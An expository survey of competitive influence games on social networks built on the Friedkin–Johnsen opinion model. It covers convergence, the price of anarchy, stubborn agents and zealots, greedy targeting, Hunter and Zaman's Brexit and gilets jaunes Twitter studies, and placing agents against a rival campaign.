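# Competitive influence games on social networks, with the Friedkin–Johnsen model as baseline

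## Opinions on a network and the Friedkin–Johnsen model

Competitive influence games are mathematical models of rivals who try to move the opinions of a population whose members also influence one another. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bypass, with one campaign for the road and another against it, and neither can speak to everybody. Each campaign reaches some residents, who then talk to relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and the vote depends on the opinions residents hold after these conversations. Both campaigns therefore gain more from persuading residents whom many others listen to. Because they compete for the same residents, each campaign's best choice of whom to target depends on whom the other targets.

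Analysing such a contest requires a rule for how opinions change when people talk and a description of what the rivals want and can do. Much of the research uses the rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people repeatedly average the opinions around them but always give some weight to the opinion they started with.

### Basic terms

A *network* is a set of people together with a record of who pays attention to whom. An *opinion* is a number that gives a person's position on an issue, say 0 for firmly against the bypass and 1 for firmly in favour. With several issues, it is a point with one coordinate per issue. The entry w_ij of the *influence matrix* W is the weight person i gives to person j. Each row sums to 1 because a person has a fixed amount of attention to divide. Rows correspond to listeners, so a very influential person has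 a column with large weights.

A *player* is a strategic actor trying to move opinions, such as one of the two campaigns. A player's *best response* is the action that serves that player best given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In a *zero-sum game*, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The bypass campaigns' game is zero-sum if each cares only about the town's average opinion. It is not zero-sum if each also counts its own spending, because both would be better off if both spent less and the average stayed the same.

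*Homophily* is the tendency of people with similar opinions or traits to be connected. If supporters of the road mostly know other supporters, a message that starts among them is less likely to reach anyone else.

### DeGroot averaging

The simplest rule for opinion change is plain averaging. In every round each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own if they give it weight:

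x(k+1) = W x(k).

Here x(k) is the list of everyone's opinions after k rounds. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the rule to the psychologist John French, who wanted to measure a person's power over a group, and to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who wanted a simple way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. Most authors call it the DeGroot model.

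Averaging cannot take anyone outside the current range of opinions, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. If attention links everyone, people with the highest opinions eventually average in lower ones, those with the lowest average in higher ones, and the range closes.

Consensus can fail in two ways. First, call a group *closed* if its members give no weight to anyone outside it. Two separate closed groups never influence each other, so each settles on its own opinion. Second, opinions can cycle. If two people simply copy each other and start at 1 and 0, they swap opinions forever. Opinions reach consensus from every starting point exactly when there is only one closed group whose members can all reach one another through chains of attention, and the lengths of the loops inside that group have no common divisor above 1. The loop condition holds if at least one member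 of the group gives some weight to their own opinion. In practice nearly everybody does, so consensus is the usual outcome.

The consensus need not be the plain average of the initial opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo work through an example of French's with three people in a line, where each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and each neighbor's. The final common opinion is 2/7 of the first person's initial opinion plus 3/7 of the middle person's plus 2/7 of the last person's. French called these shares *social power*.

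Consensus is an unrealistic prediction for towns and electorates. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, quote the sociologist David Krackhardt's observation that "in the real world consensus is usually not reached". A model in which everyone ends up agreeing also makes competition between campaigns strange, because they can compete only over the single number on which everyone will agree.

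### The Friedkin–Johnsen update

Friedkin and Johnsen changed one thing. Each person i has a *stubbornness* θ_i between 0 and 1, which is the weight that person keeps on their initial opinion in every round. The rest, 1 − θ_i, goes to the weighted average of the opinions around them:

x_i(k+1) = (1 − θ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + θ_i x_i(0).

If Θ is the table with the stubbornness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, the same rule for everybody at once is

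x(k+1) = (I − Θ)W x(k) + Θ x(0).

If every θ_i is 0, the model reduces to DeGroot averaging, in which initial opinions enter only at the start and then blend together. A person with θ_i = 1 never changes their opinion. The last term sustains disagreement by bringing initial opinions back in every round.

To find where the process ends, look for opinions x* that the update leaves unchanged. Putting x* on both sides and solving gives

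x* = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ x(0).

We write V for the matrix that multiplies x(0). The entries of V are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions, and V_ij is the weight of person j's initial opinion in person i's final opinion. Every final opinion therefore lies between the lowest and highest initial opinions.

A person's weight in the final average opinion is the average share that their initial opinion has in everyone's final opinions. Because each row of V adds up to 1, these weights also add up to 1 over the whole population. *Fairness in Opinion-Formation Dynamics* (Theologis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2026) calls this the zero-sum nature of influence in the model. If one person's weight increases, the combined weight of the others must fall by the same amount, even when no one is campaigning.

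In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks with Stubborn Agents*, Ghaderi and Srikant interpret V using a random walk. In the notation used here, the walk starts at person i. At each person k it reaches, it stops with probability θ_k and otherwise moves to someone k listens to, chosen with the probabilities in row k of W. V_ij is the probability that the walk stops at person j, so person i's final opinion is the expected initial opinion of the person where the walk stops.

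### When the process settles

The walk also suggests when the formula can break down. The formula holds only if the walk eventually stops, and the walk can fail to stop only if it can enter a group of people who listen to no one outside the group and have no stubbornness (every θ_i is 0). Gentil and Bhaya (2026) prove in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* that the effect of the starting point dies out if and only if the network has no such group.

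Their argument is short. Take two runs of the model with the same initial opinions as anchors but different opinions in the first round of talk. The gap between the runs evolves by (I − Θ)W alone, because the anchor terms cancel. In each round a person's new gap is at most (1 − θ_i) times a weighted average of the gaps around them, so the largest gap cannot grow. Now suppose that some pattern of gaps repeats itself round after round without shrinking, and look at the people with the largest gap, M. Each of them satisfies

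M = (1 − θ_i) × (weighted average of the gaps of those they listen to) ≤ (1 − θ_i) M.

This is possible only if θ_i is 0 and everyone they listen to also has gap M. So the people with the largest gap form a closed group with no stubbornness in it. If no such group exists, the gaps shrink to zero. In a network where chains of attention lead from everyone to everyone else, the only closed group is the whole population, so one slightly stubborn person is enough to make the gaps shrink to zero.

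If everyone is at least slightly stubborn, opinions also converge at a guaranteed minimum speed. For example, when the least stubborn person has θ = 0.2, the distance to the final opinions shrinks by at least a fifth in every round.

The process can still settle when the network contains a closed group without stubbornness. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, call the members of such a group oblivious and show that they follow DeGroot averaging only among themselves. The whole model converges if that averaging converges and fails to settle if it cycles. When the averaging converges, the group's agreed opinion influences everyone who listens to the group.

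Proskurnikov and Tempo build an example on a matrix W that Friedkin and Johnsen estimated from an experiment with four people. One person gave full weight to their own opinion, and the others divided their attention among the group. The initial opinions in the example are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, with the immovable person at 0.6. Under DeGroot averaging, all four end at 0.6. If each person's stubbornness instead equals the weight they give themselves in W, the final opinions are about 0.17, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.67. Three people have moved a long way towards the immovable one, but the group still disagrees. The weights come from real people but the initial opinions do not, so the example illustrates the model without testing it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people really change their minds this way.

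Initial opinions sustain disagreement only if people keep returning to the same ones. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) study a series of discussions in which the final opinions of one become the initial opinions of the next, as might happen in a long negotiation. Their example has five people with equal weights and θ = 1/10, one of whom starts at 1 and the others at 0. Over many discussions, all five converge to the average, 1/5. If instead each discussion ends with a vote, and anyone too far from the median refuses to move at all in the next one, the same lone dissenter brings the group to a consensus of 5/7. The update and the weights are the same in both cases. The outcome depends on what people treat as their initial opinion and how firmly they hold it from one discussion to the next, and a modeller has to defend these assumptions separately for each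 application.

### An example by hand: three people in a line

Put three people in a line. The two at the ends listen only to the one in the middle, and the one in the middle listens equally to both ends. The influence matrix has rows (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0). Everyone has θ = 1/2, and the initial opinions are (1, 0, 0). At the final opinions each person sits halfway between their initial opinion and the average of those they listen to:

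x₁ = 1/2 + x₂/2
x₂ = (x₁ + x₃)/4
x₃ = x₂/2

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives x₂ = (1/2 + x₂)/4, so 3x₂ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/6. Then x₁ = 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12 and x₃ = 1/12, so the final opinions are (7/12, 1/6, 1/12).

The opinions converge quickly. They are (1/2, 1/4, 0) after one round, (5/8, 1/8, 1/8) after two, (9/16, 3/16, 1/16) after three, and (19/32, 5/32, 3/32) after four, when each is within about 0.01 of its limit. The first person has moved well down from 1. The middle person has moved a little towards the first, and the last person, who hears of the first only through the middle, has barely moved.

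Without stubbornness, the same three people's opinions would never settle. They would run (1, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 0) and so on, because nobody in this line gives weight to their own current opinion and every loop has even length. In French's version of the line, people do give themselves weight, and they end in agreement at 2/7. Stubbornness here stops the oscillation and leaves a gap of half a unit between the two ends.

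The matrix V for this line shows how far each initial opinion carries:

| | Share of person 1's initial opinion | Share of person 2's | Share of person 3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person 1's final opinion | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| In person 2's final opinion | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| In person 3's final opinion | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Column total | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

Each row sums to 1, as it must. Raising the middle person's initial opinion by one unit raises the sum of the final opinions by 4/3, compared with 5/6 for a person at either end. A campaign that can visit only one person should clearly visit the middle person, and so should its rival.

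Campaigns usually influence people during the discussion and leave their initial opinions unchanged. The *influence centrality* r_i is the change in the sum of final opinions when one unit is added to person i's opinion in every round. In the line, r_i is 8/3 for the middle person and 5/3 for each end. These values are the column totals divided by the stubbornness θ = 1/2, because a change in an initial opinion is scaled by θ when it enters each round, while a push during the discussion is added in full.

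### The people as players

So far nobody in the network has chosen anything; they have followed a rule. Bindel and colleagues point out that the same rule describes people who each pick the opinion that is most comfortable for them. Suppose person i pays a cost for expressing an opinion z:

θ_i (z − x_i(0))² + (1 − θ_i) Σ_j w_ij (z − x_j)².

Person i dislikes departing from their initial opinion and disagreeing with those they listen to, and both kinds of discomfort grow with the square of the distance. The cost is smallest where its derivative in z is zero. Because the weights sum to 1, this happens at θ_i x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j, which is the Friedkin–Johnsen update (for people who give no weight to their own current opinion). In each round of averaging, everyone therefore makes a best response to the others' previous opinions. The final opinions are a Nash equilibrium, meaning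 that nobody can lower their own cost by changing their opinion while everyone else's stays the same. The equilibrium is unique under the condition for convergence given above. If the network is connected and nobody is stubborn, every state of full agreement is an equilibrium, and the group's final opinions depend on its initial ones.

An equilibrium need not minimise the group's total cost. Bindel and colleagues divide the total cost at the equilibrium by the lowest total that any set of opinions could achieve, a ratio known as the *price of anarchy*. Their standard example is again a line of three, with initial opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, where everyone gives weight 1 to their initial opinion and weight 1 to each neighbour. At the equilibrium, the middle person stays at 1/2 and the ends move to 1/4 and 3/4, for a total cost of 3/8. If the ends moved further, to 1/3 and 2/3, the total would fall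 to its minimum of 1/3, so the ratio is 9/8. The ends stop too early because each considers only their own cost and ignores how moving further would reduce the middle person's cost.

Bindel and colleagues prove that the total cost at equilibrium is at worst 9/8 times the lowest possible total cost on any undirected network, where any two people give each other the same weight. A cruder bound of 2 can be proved in three lines. The equilibrium opinions minimise a function that counts each disagreement between neighbours once, while the total cost counts it twice because it adds to both neighbours' costs. So the total cost at equilibrium is at most twice that function's minimum, and that minimum is no larger than the lowest possible total cost.

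The sharper bound comes from splitting the initial opinions into patterns that do not interact (the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian matrix, which records who is tied to whom and how strongly). For each pattern the ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest cost is

(λ + 4)(λ + 1) / (λ + 2)²,

where λ ≥ 0 measures how much tension the pattern puts on the ties. The ratio is 1 when λ is 0, climbs to 9/8 at λ = 2, and falls back towards 1 as λ grows. This fits intuition. If ties hardly matter, people do what they like at little cost to others, and if ties are very strong everyone nearly agrees whatever they intend. The waste lies in between.

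The bound also holds when people put different weights on their initial opinions, so it covers the worked example above. The example's θ = 1/2 for all three people corresponds to weight 1 on each tie, weight 1 on each end person's initial opinion, and weight 2 on the middle person's. The total cost is then 43/72 at the equilibrium (7/12, 1/6, 1/12) and 8/15 at the opinions that minimize it, (7/15, 1/5, 2/15). The ratio is about 1.12, just under the bound.

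The 9/8 bound for undirected networks also holds in some extensions of the model. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for opinions on several connected topics. It also shows that penalties that grow faster than quadratically give a lower worst case, but no smooth convex penalty brings it below 2/(e ln 2), about 1.06. *Opinion Formation Games with Aggregation and Negative Influence*, by Epitropou, Fotakis and colleagues, adds a term for people who also care how far the average public opinion lies from their own belief. If weights are equal in both directions and everyone cares equally about the average, the worst case is still 9/8 plus an amount that vanishes as the population grows. However, people may now exaggerate to pull the average towards their own beliefs, so final opinions no longer always stay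 within the range of the initial ones.

On directed networks, by contrast, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost can grow without limit. Take one person with initial opinion 1 who listens to nobody, and n − 1 followers with initial opinion 0 who all listen to that person. Each follower settles at 1/2 and has a cost of 1/2, so the total cost is (n − 1)/2. If the leader moved to 0, the leader's cost would be 1 and everyone else's would be 0. With 101 people, the total cost is 50 at equilibrium and at most 1 at the optimum, and the ratio keeps growing as followers join. The leader has no reason to move because the leader listens to none of the followers, so their disagreement does not add to the leader's cost.

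The ratio can be large even without large audiences. Bindel and colleagues build a tree in which each person has only eight direct followers and the ratio still grows like the cube root of the population. Two people are enough if one of them cares very little about their initial opinion and listens to nobody. Feedback can lower costs a good deal. If the leader of the star starts to listen to one follower, the leader's opinion drops to 2/3, the followers' opinions drop to 1/3, and each ordinary follower's cost falls from 1/2 to 2/9.

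Directed networks where influence is roughly balanced fall between these cases. If every tie has weight 1 and everyone has as many listeners as people they listen to, the ratio is at most d + 1, where d is the largest number of listeners anyone has. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2016) widens the set of directed networks known to have a bounded ratio, and gives an example just outside its conditions where the ratio is again unbounded.

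For influence games, the directed results matter more than the 9/8 bound, because a broadcaster or a campaign, like the leader of the star, speaks to many people and adjusts to none of them. The cost only adds up people's discomfort at disagreeing with themselves and with others, so a population can have a low total cost and still be wrong about the bypass.

In most games built on this model, the players are outside the network. Gentil and Bhaya explicitly distinguish the strategic actors, who are outside decision-makers, from the people in the network, who just follow the Friedkin–Johnsen update. From here on, *player* means an outside actor unless the members of the network are choosing what to express.

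### Notation, and a warning about other authors' symbols

The symbols below keep one meaning throughout.

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_i(k), x_i(0) | Person i's opinion after k rounds; person i's initial opinion |
| W, w_ij | Influence matrix; the weight person i gives to person j, with each row summing to 1 |
| θ_i, Θ | Stubbornness: the weight, from 0 to 1, that person i keeps on the initial opinion; the diagonal matrix of these values |
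| Stubborn agent | A node with θ = 1, which never moves |
| r_i | Influence centrality: the change in the sum of final opinions when person i receives a unit push |
| Learning rate | How far an opinion moves towards a message in one round |
| σ | Width of the interaction kernel, the function that gives the chance that two people interact from the distance between their opinions; a small σ means strong homophily |
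| Price of competition | Total cost at the Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the players could reach together |

Notation varies between papers, and the same letter sometimes has opposite meanings. Gentil and Bhaya write stubbornness as θ, as here, and so do Wang and colleagues. Parsegov and colleagues use λ_i for *susceptibility*, the weight a person gives to others, so their λ_i equals 1 − θ_i and their update is ΛW x(k) + (I − Λ) x(0). In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026), λ_i is stubbornness and the update is (I − Λ)W x(k) + Λ x(0), so a person with λ_i = 0.9 gives others a weight of 0.1, rather than 0.9 as in Parsegov and colleagues' notation.

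The letter α is also ambiguous. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020) uses α_i for susceptibility to persuasion but calls it the "resistance parameter", which suggests the opposite. Theologis and colleagues write stubbornness as a_i.

Ghaderi and Srikant instead put a weight K_i on the initial opinion and a weight of 1 on each of a person's d_i neighbours, which makes θ_i = K_i/(d_i + K_i). Under this convention, setting K_i = 1 for everybody makes people with fewer neighbours more stubborn, with θ = 1/2 for someone with one neighbour and θ = 1/10 for someone with nine. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) distinguishes two variants of the model, general and variational, and notes that the literature treats them as interchangeable.

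Terminology also varies. Parsegov and colleagues call anyone with θ above 0 "stubborn" and anyone with θ = 1 "totally stubborn". Proskurnikov and Tempo call anyone with θ above 0 "prejudiced" and keep "stubborn" for people whose opinion never changes. Following Friedkin, they use "influence centrality" for a person's weight in the final average opinion, which equals θ_i r_i divided by the number of people. Their otherwise careful tutorial mistakenly gives Λ = 0 as the case in which the Friedkin–Johnsen model becomes DeGroot averaging. Under its own convention, where λ is susceptibility, that case is Λ = I.

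## How stubborn agents pull the rest of a network

Nobody in town influences the two bypass campaigns, so each is a stubborn agent (θ = 1) in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. A party leader, a newspaper or a fake account with a fixed message is also a stubborn agent. The effect of such agents is easiest to see when everyone else has no stubbornness (θ = 0) and only averages the opinions around them.

The ordinary people's initial opinions then wash out. In the Friedkin–Johnsen fixed point each initial opinion enters multiplied by its owner's stubbornness, so an opinion with θ = 0 contributes nothing. Let W_RR hold the weights ordinary people give one another, W_RS the weights they give the stubborn agents, and x_S the stubborn agents' opinions. The ordinary people end at

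x_R = (I − W_RR)⁻¹ W_RS x_S,

provided that a chain of attention leads from every one of them to some stubborn agent. Like V, the matrix in front of x_S holds weights, so each person ends at a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions.

If there is only one stubborn agent, the whole population ends up agreeing with it, even if only one person listens to it directly. The same happens with several stubborn agents who share an opinion. People with θ = 0 can keep disagreeing with each other only if at least two stubborn agents hold different opinions.

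### The weights as a random walk

The random walk that Ghaderi and Srikant use to interpret V can now stop only at a stubborn agent. A stubborn agent's weight in person i's final opinion is the probability that a walk starting at i hits that agent before any other stubborn agent, because both quantities solve the same equations. The probability of hitting a given agent first is the average of that probability over the walk's possible next positions, just as a person's final opinion is the average of their neighbors' opinions.

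Take a line of four. A stubborn agent with opinion −1 sits at one end, another with opinion +1 sits at the other, and Ana and Ben stand between them, with Ana beside the −1 agent. Each listens equally to both neighbours:

a = (−1 + b)/2, b = (a + 1)/2.

The solution is a = −1/3 and b = +1/3. Let h be the chance that a walk from Ana reaches the −1 agent before the +1 agent. Half the time, it goes straight to the −1 agent. Otherwise it moves to Ben, and from there it returns to Ana half the time. So h = 1/2 + h/4, which gives h = 2/3. Ana's final opinion is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, as before.

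Ghaderi and Srikant also treat the network as an electrical circuit. Every tie is a wire of equal resistance, every stubborn agent is a battery that holds its node at a fixed voltage, and each person's final opinion is the voltage at their node. On a line between two stubborn agents, opinions therefore change by equal steps from one end to the other.

The same analysis covers people who are only partly stubborn. Ghaderi and Srikant give each of them a private stubborn agent that holds the person's initial opinion and that nobody else hears. These private agents weaken the pull of the public ones. If Ana and Ben both start at 0 and have θ = 1/2, they end at −1/5 and +1/5 instead of −1/3 and +1/3.

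Convergence can be slow. In a population of 1,000 where everybody listens equally to everybody else and one member is stubborn, each ordinary person gives that member 1/999 of their attention, so the gap between the crowd and the stubborn member shrinks by about a thousandth per round and takes roughly 700 rounds to halve. Adding stubborn agents speeds up convergence. Nearly all the results on placement concern the equilibrium, but a campaign with a polling day may care much more about the first twenty rounds.

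### Random meetings and agents who listen a little

People rarely consult all their contacts at once. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) model people who meet one contact at a time, at random moments, and move part of the way towards that contact's opinion. With two disagreeing stubborn agents, the opinions of those who hear both keep fluctuating, and only their averages over time converge. On the same line of four, these averages equal the values found above.

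Their model includes the *voter model* as a special case, in which each person holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies the opinion of a random contact. Stubborn agents are usually called *zealots* in this literature. A person's long-run chance of holding a given opinion is the chance that the first stubborn agent the walk reaches holds that opinion. Ana is always at either −1 or +1, and she spends two thirds of her time at −1 and one third at +1.

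Acemoglu, Como and colleagues also prove that in some large networks each stubborn agent has nearly the same influence on almost everybody. This holds when the walk's position barely depends on where it started long before it meets a stubborn agent. That happens when few ties lead to stubborn agents and no part of the network is hard to leave. Most people then have nearly the same expected opinion, whether or not they know a stubborn agent. Several standard models of large random networks satisfy the condition.

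The long-run result changes if stubborn agents occasionally update their opinions. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study such "forceful" agents, who still pull others strongly. The population then reaches consensus on a random value, and forceful agents have more than an equal share of influence over it. The size of this excess depends on whom they listen to. In a well-mixed network, they are moderated by hearing the wider society's opinions before they have spread their own. The distortion is greatest when they listen mainly to people they have already influenced. Over a short campaign, an agent who listens once a year would look like one who never listens, so the choice between modelling agents as forceful or fully stubborn depends largely on the time horizon.

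### Where one actor should place an agent

Suppose the +1 side can add a second stubborn agent to the line of four and have one person listen to it. If Ana does, she averages −1, +1 and Ben's opinion, so a = b/3. Ben's equation is unchanged, and Ana ends at 0.2 and Ben at 0.6. If Ben listens to the new agent instead, Ana ends at −0.2 and Ben at 0.6. The sum of their opinions, which was 0 before the new agent was added, rises to 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the +1 side does better by influencing Ana, who is next to the opposing agent.

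The comparison follows from a general rule. When an agent with opinion 1 gains person i as a listener, the sum of final opinions rises by

(1 − x_i) × R_i,

where x_i is person i's present opinion and R_i measures how far a pull on person i carries through the network once the new tie exists. Here R_i is 3/5 for both people. Ana is 4/3 away from the agent's opinion and Ben is 2/3 away, which gives 0.8 and 0.4. A good target is someone whom others hear and who does not already agree.

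Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, prove that the sum of opinions, and so the mean, is a *monotone submodular* function of the set of targets. Monotone means that adding a target never lowers the sum. Submodular means that a given target adds no more when the agent already has other targets than it would without them. Both properties follow from the rule. The function is monotone because neither factor is ever negative. It is submodular because earlier targets shrink both factors. They raise everybody's opinion towards 1, which reduces the distance 1 − x_i, and they give the random walk more places to stop, so a pull on one person carries less far and R_i falls. In the line, targeting Ben adds 0.4 if he is the only target but 0.2 if Ana is already one, because the pair then ends at 0.25 and 0.75.

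Submodularity matters because the best set of targets is very hard to find directly. For example, there are far too many ways to choose 100 people out of 80,000 to check them all. The *greedy* method picks the single best target, then the best addition to it, and so on. For any monotone submodular function, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. Greedily picking twice as many targets guarantees at least 86% of what the best set of the original size would gain.

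The guarantee does not cover every aim a campaign might have. Hunter and Zaman show that the number of people above a threshold, such as those willing to vote for the road, need not be submodular. The variance of opinions, a measure of polarisation, need not even be monotone. They illustrate the differences on a line of 50 people between stubborn agents at 0 and 1:

| Aim | Value before | Value after greedy targeting | Targets used |
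|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the mean opinion | 0.500 | 0.988 | 9 |
| Raise the number of people above 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| Raise the variance | 0.082 | 0.232 | 7 |
| Lower the variance | 0.082 | 0.002 | 3 |

For the second aim, it is enough to target the person beside the agent at 0. The agents at 0 and 1 now pull this person equally hard, and the rest of the line adds a slight upward pull, so the person settles at about 0.505. Everyone further along the line settles higher. A campaign that needs a majority should therefore choose its targets quite differently from one that wants enthusiasm, even on the same network.

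### Tests on Twitter data

Hunter and Zaman then applied the method to Twitter users who discussed two political events. The Brexit data cover 104,755 users, 27 million tweets and 18.5 million follower ties between September 2018 and February 2019. The data on the French *gilets jaunes* protests cover 40,456 users, 3.2 million tweets and 2.3 million ties from February to May 2019.

To estimate every user's opinion, Hunter and Zaman took people whose profiles carried strongly partisan hashtags, labelled all their tweets 0 or 1 by side, and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. On tweets held back from training, it was right 86% of the time for Brexit and 83% for the protests. Each user's opinion was the average score of their tweets. Hunter and Zaman classed users below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn, which gave 23,705 stubborn users in the Brexit network and 1,973 in the protest network.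 The remaining users got θ = 0, and the weight each gave to an account they followed depended on how often that account posted.

The equilibrium formula predicted everybody else's opinions from the stubborn users' opinions alone, and its predictions correlated with the measured opinions at 0.78 in both networks. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence that the stubborn users caused the others' opinions, because people tend to follow accounts they already agree with (homophily). A user who follows mostly Leave supporters would probably score as a Leave supporter even if nobody on Twitter had ever changed anyone's mind, and a formula that averages the opinions of the accounts a user follows would predict this correctly. Separating influence from homophily would require data on how opinions changed after people saw new posts.

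Hunter and Zaman calculated the targeting results on these networks by adding a simulated agent with opinion 1 that posts at the average rate, and assuming that its chosen targets follow it. Checking every user at every step would take too long, so they considered only the 1,000 users with the highest *harmonic influence centrality*. A person's harmonic influence centrality is the change in the average opinion of the others when that person becomes stubborn and flips from 0 to 1. The influence centrality r instead measures the effect of a push on a person who goes on listening. In the previous section's line of three, where everyone has θ = 1/2, harmonic influence centrality is 1/2 for the middle person and 3/14 for each end.

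With 100 targets, the greedy method moved 1,197 Brexit users and 403 protest users above 0.5. Hunter and Zaman conclude that targeting was more efficient in the Brexit network, where only 7.4% of the non-stubborn users started above the threshold, against 73.7% in the protest network. Part of the difference is due to network size, since the users moved were about 1.5% of the non-stubborn users in the Brexit network and 1.0% in the protest network. The mean opinion rose quickly over the first hundred or so targets, then more slowly at a steady rate. Greedy selection raised it most, followed by choosing users by harmonic influence centrality, then by number of followers, and last by how often they posted.

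These shifts are probably larger than they would be among real people, because the model gives 81,043 Brexit users no attachment to their starting opinions. For example, in the line of four, the second +1 agent beside Ana raises the sum of opinions by 0.8 when θ = 0, but by only about 0.30 when θ = 1/2 and initial opinions are 0.

Hunter and Zaman also model people whose opinions become harder to change over time. In this second model, users see noisy posts at random times, and each user's learning rate (how far an opinion moves towards a message) falls as the conversation goes on. They prove that expected opinions still reach the same equilibrium if the learning rates do not fall too fast. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall slowly enough because their sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, opinions can stop changing before they reach the equilibrium, and initial opinions may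 persist.

### Placing agents against a rival already in place

The opposing agents were only background in the examples above. Yildiz, Ozdaglar, Acemoglu and colleagues (2013) made the opponent explicit in the voter model. One side knows where the other opinion's stubborn agents are and must choose where to place a fixed number of its own to raise the long-run expected share of its opinion. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) treats the averaging version with a single new agent. It looks for a way to compute harmonic influence centrality, a measure devised for this problem, without a map of the whole network.

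An actor can enter the network in two ways. It can recruit a member, who then holds the actor's opinion permanently, or it can stay outside and win listeners. Bini, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Graph structure based Heuristics for Optimal Targeting in Social Networks*, study the second way, with agents at +1 and −1 and the −1 side's listeners already fixed. They solve the case in which all N ordinary people know one another. Let p people listen to the +1 agent only, q to the −1 agent only, and r to both. The average final opinion is

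(N + 2)(p − q) / [(N + 2)(p + q) + 2(N + 1)r].

When N is large, this is very nearly (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the total numbers of listeners on each side. The same approximation holds on any well-mixed network whose ties run both ways with equal weight. On such a network, any new listener helps a side by about the same amount, because a popular person gives each contact a smaller share of attention. Popularity matters more when a side recruits a permanent supporter, because all of that person's contacts then hear a fixed opinion.

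Hunter and Zaman's simulation on a random network fits this approximation. The network has 100 people with about ten contacts each and one stubborn member on either side. The mean opinion starts at 0.530. If the two stubborn members have ten ties each, nine more ties for the upper side should raise the mean to about 0.68, and the simulated value was 0.692. On the line of 50 people, which mixes badly, nine well-chosen targets raised the mean nearly to 1.

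Bini and colleagues use their formula to decide whether a player should approach the rival's listeners. A player who will end up with more listeners than the rival should target them first, and a player who will end up with fewer should avoid them. The difference p − q is the same either way, but sharing listeners makes the denominator slightly smaller, which moves the average further from zero and benefits whichever side is ahead. Suppose N = 10 and the rival has two listeners. With three links, a player who targets both of them and one other person gets an average of 0.214, compared with 0.200 for targeting three people who don't listen to the rival. With one link, the average is −0.333 if the player targets someone who doesn't listen to the rival and −0.353 if the player targets one of the rival's listeners. The effect is small here and shrinks as N grows, but the rule needs no equilibrium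 calculation, and Bini and colleagues use it to build a fast method for general networks.

Resistance can reverse the usual advice to target the most connected people. In *Resisting Influence* (2018), people in a voter model have a native opinion and, after outside influence changes it, spontaneously switch back with some probability. An outside controller's best plan is to concentrate on the most connected people when this probability is low and on the least connected when it is high. One possible explanation is that influence that soon wears off has no time to spread through a hub, so the controller does better with people whose opinions it can maintain directly.

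### Two stubborn groups

Now let both sides have many agents. Suppose z₁ stubborn agents hold opinion 1, z₀ hold opinion 0, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. All the ordinary people end at the same value,

z₁ / (z₀ + z₁).

In a fully connected network, the number of ordinary people does not affect the final average opinion. Against 100 opposing agents, 150 can hold the average at 0.6 in a village or a country, although the country takes far longer to get there. *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots* (2020) proves that this result also holds, in expectation, for any connected network when the zealots are placed at random. It uses the result to calculate how many zealots to add to a polarised community to reach a chosen average. A player who can choose positions should do at least as well as one who places agents at random.

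*Opinion control in complex networks* (2014) notes that zealots for opposite opinions keep both opinions alive in the voter model, so neither side can win outright. Without zealots, the classical model ends in agreement on a finite network. A weak opponent with a few permanent supporters is therefore harder to eliminate than a large group of ordinary people who agree.

Plain averaging also rewards extreme opinions without limit, because an agent's pull on a listener grows with the distance between their opinions. An agent that wants to raise the mean should therefore always express the highest opinion available. This is implausible for real audiences, who can stop listening. If the chance that two people interact falls with the distance d between their opinions as exp(−d²/2σ²), the expected pull is proportional to d exp(−d²/2σ²). The pull is largest at d = σ, so a moderately distant agent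 moves people more than an extreme one.

*A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread* (DeBuse and Warnick, 2024) simulates networks in which influencers can lose listeners. Fifty people hold opinions on three topics, give more weight to those who resemble them, and redraw their ties at every step, with similar people more likely to connect. Without influencers, they sort themselves into like-minded groups. A stubborn account in such a network tends to reach those who already agree with it. The paper therefore adds a "strategic" account, which expresses an opinion close to those of its contacts but shifted towards its goal, so that they keep listening. A third type of account repeats the most common opinion among its contacts, and in the simulations it strengthened the opinion that was already dominant.

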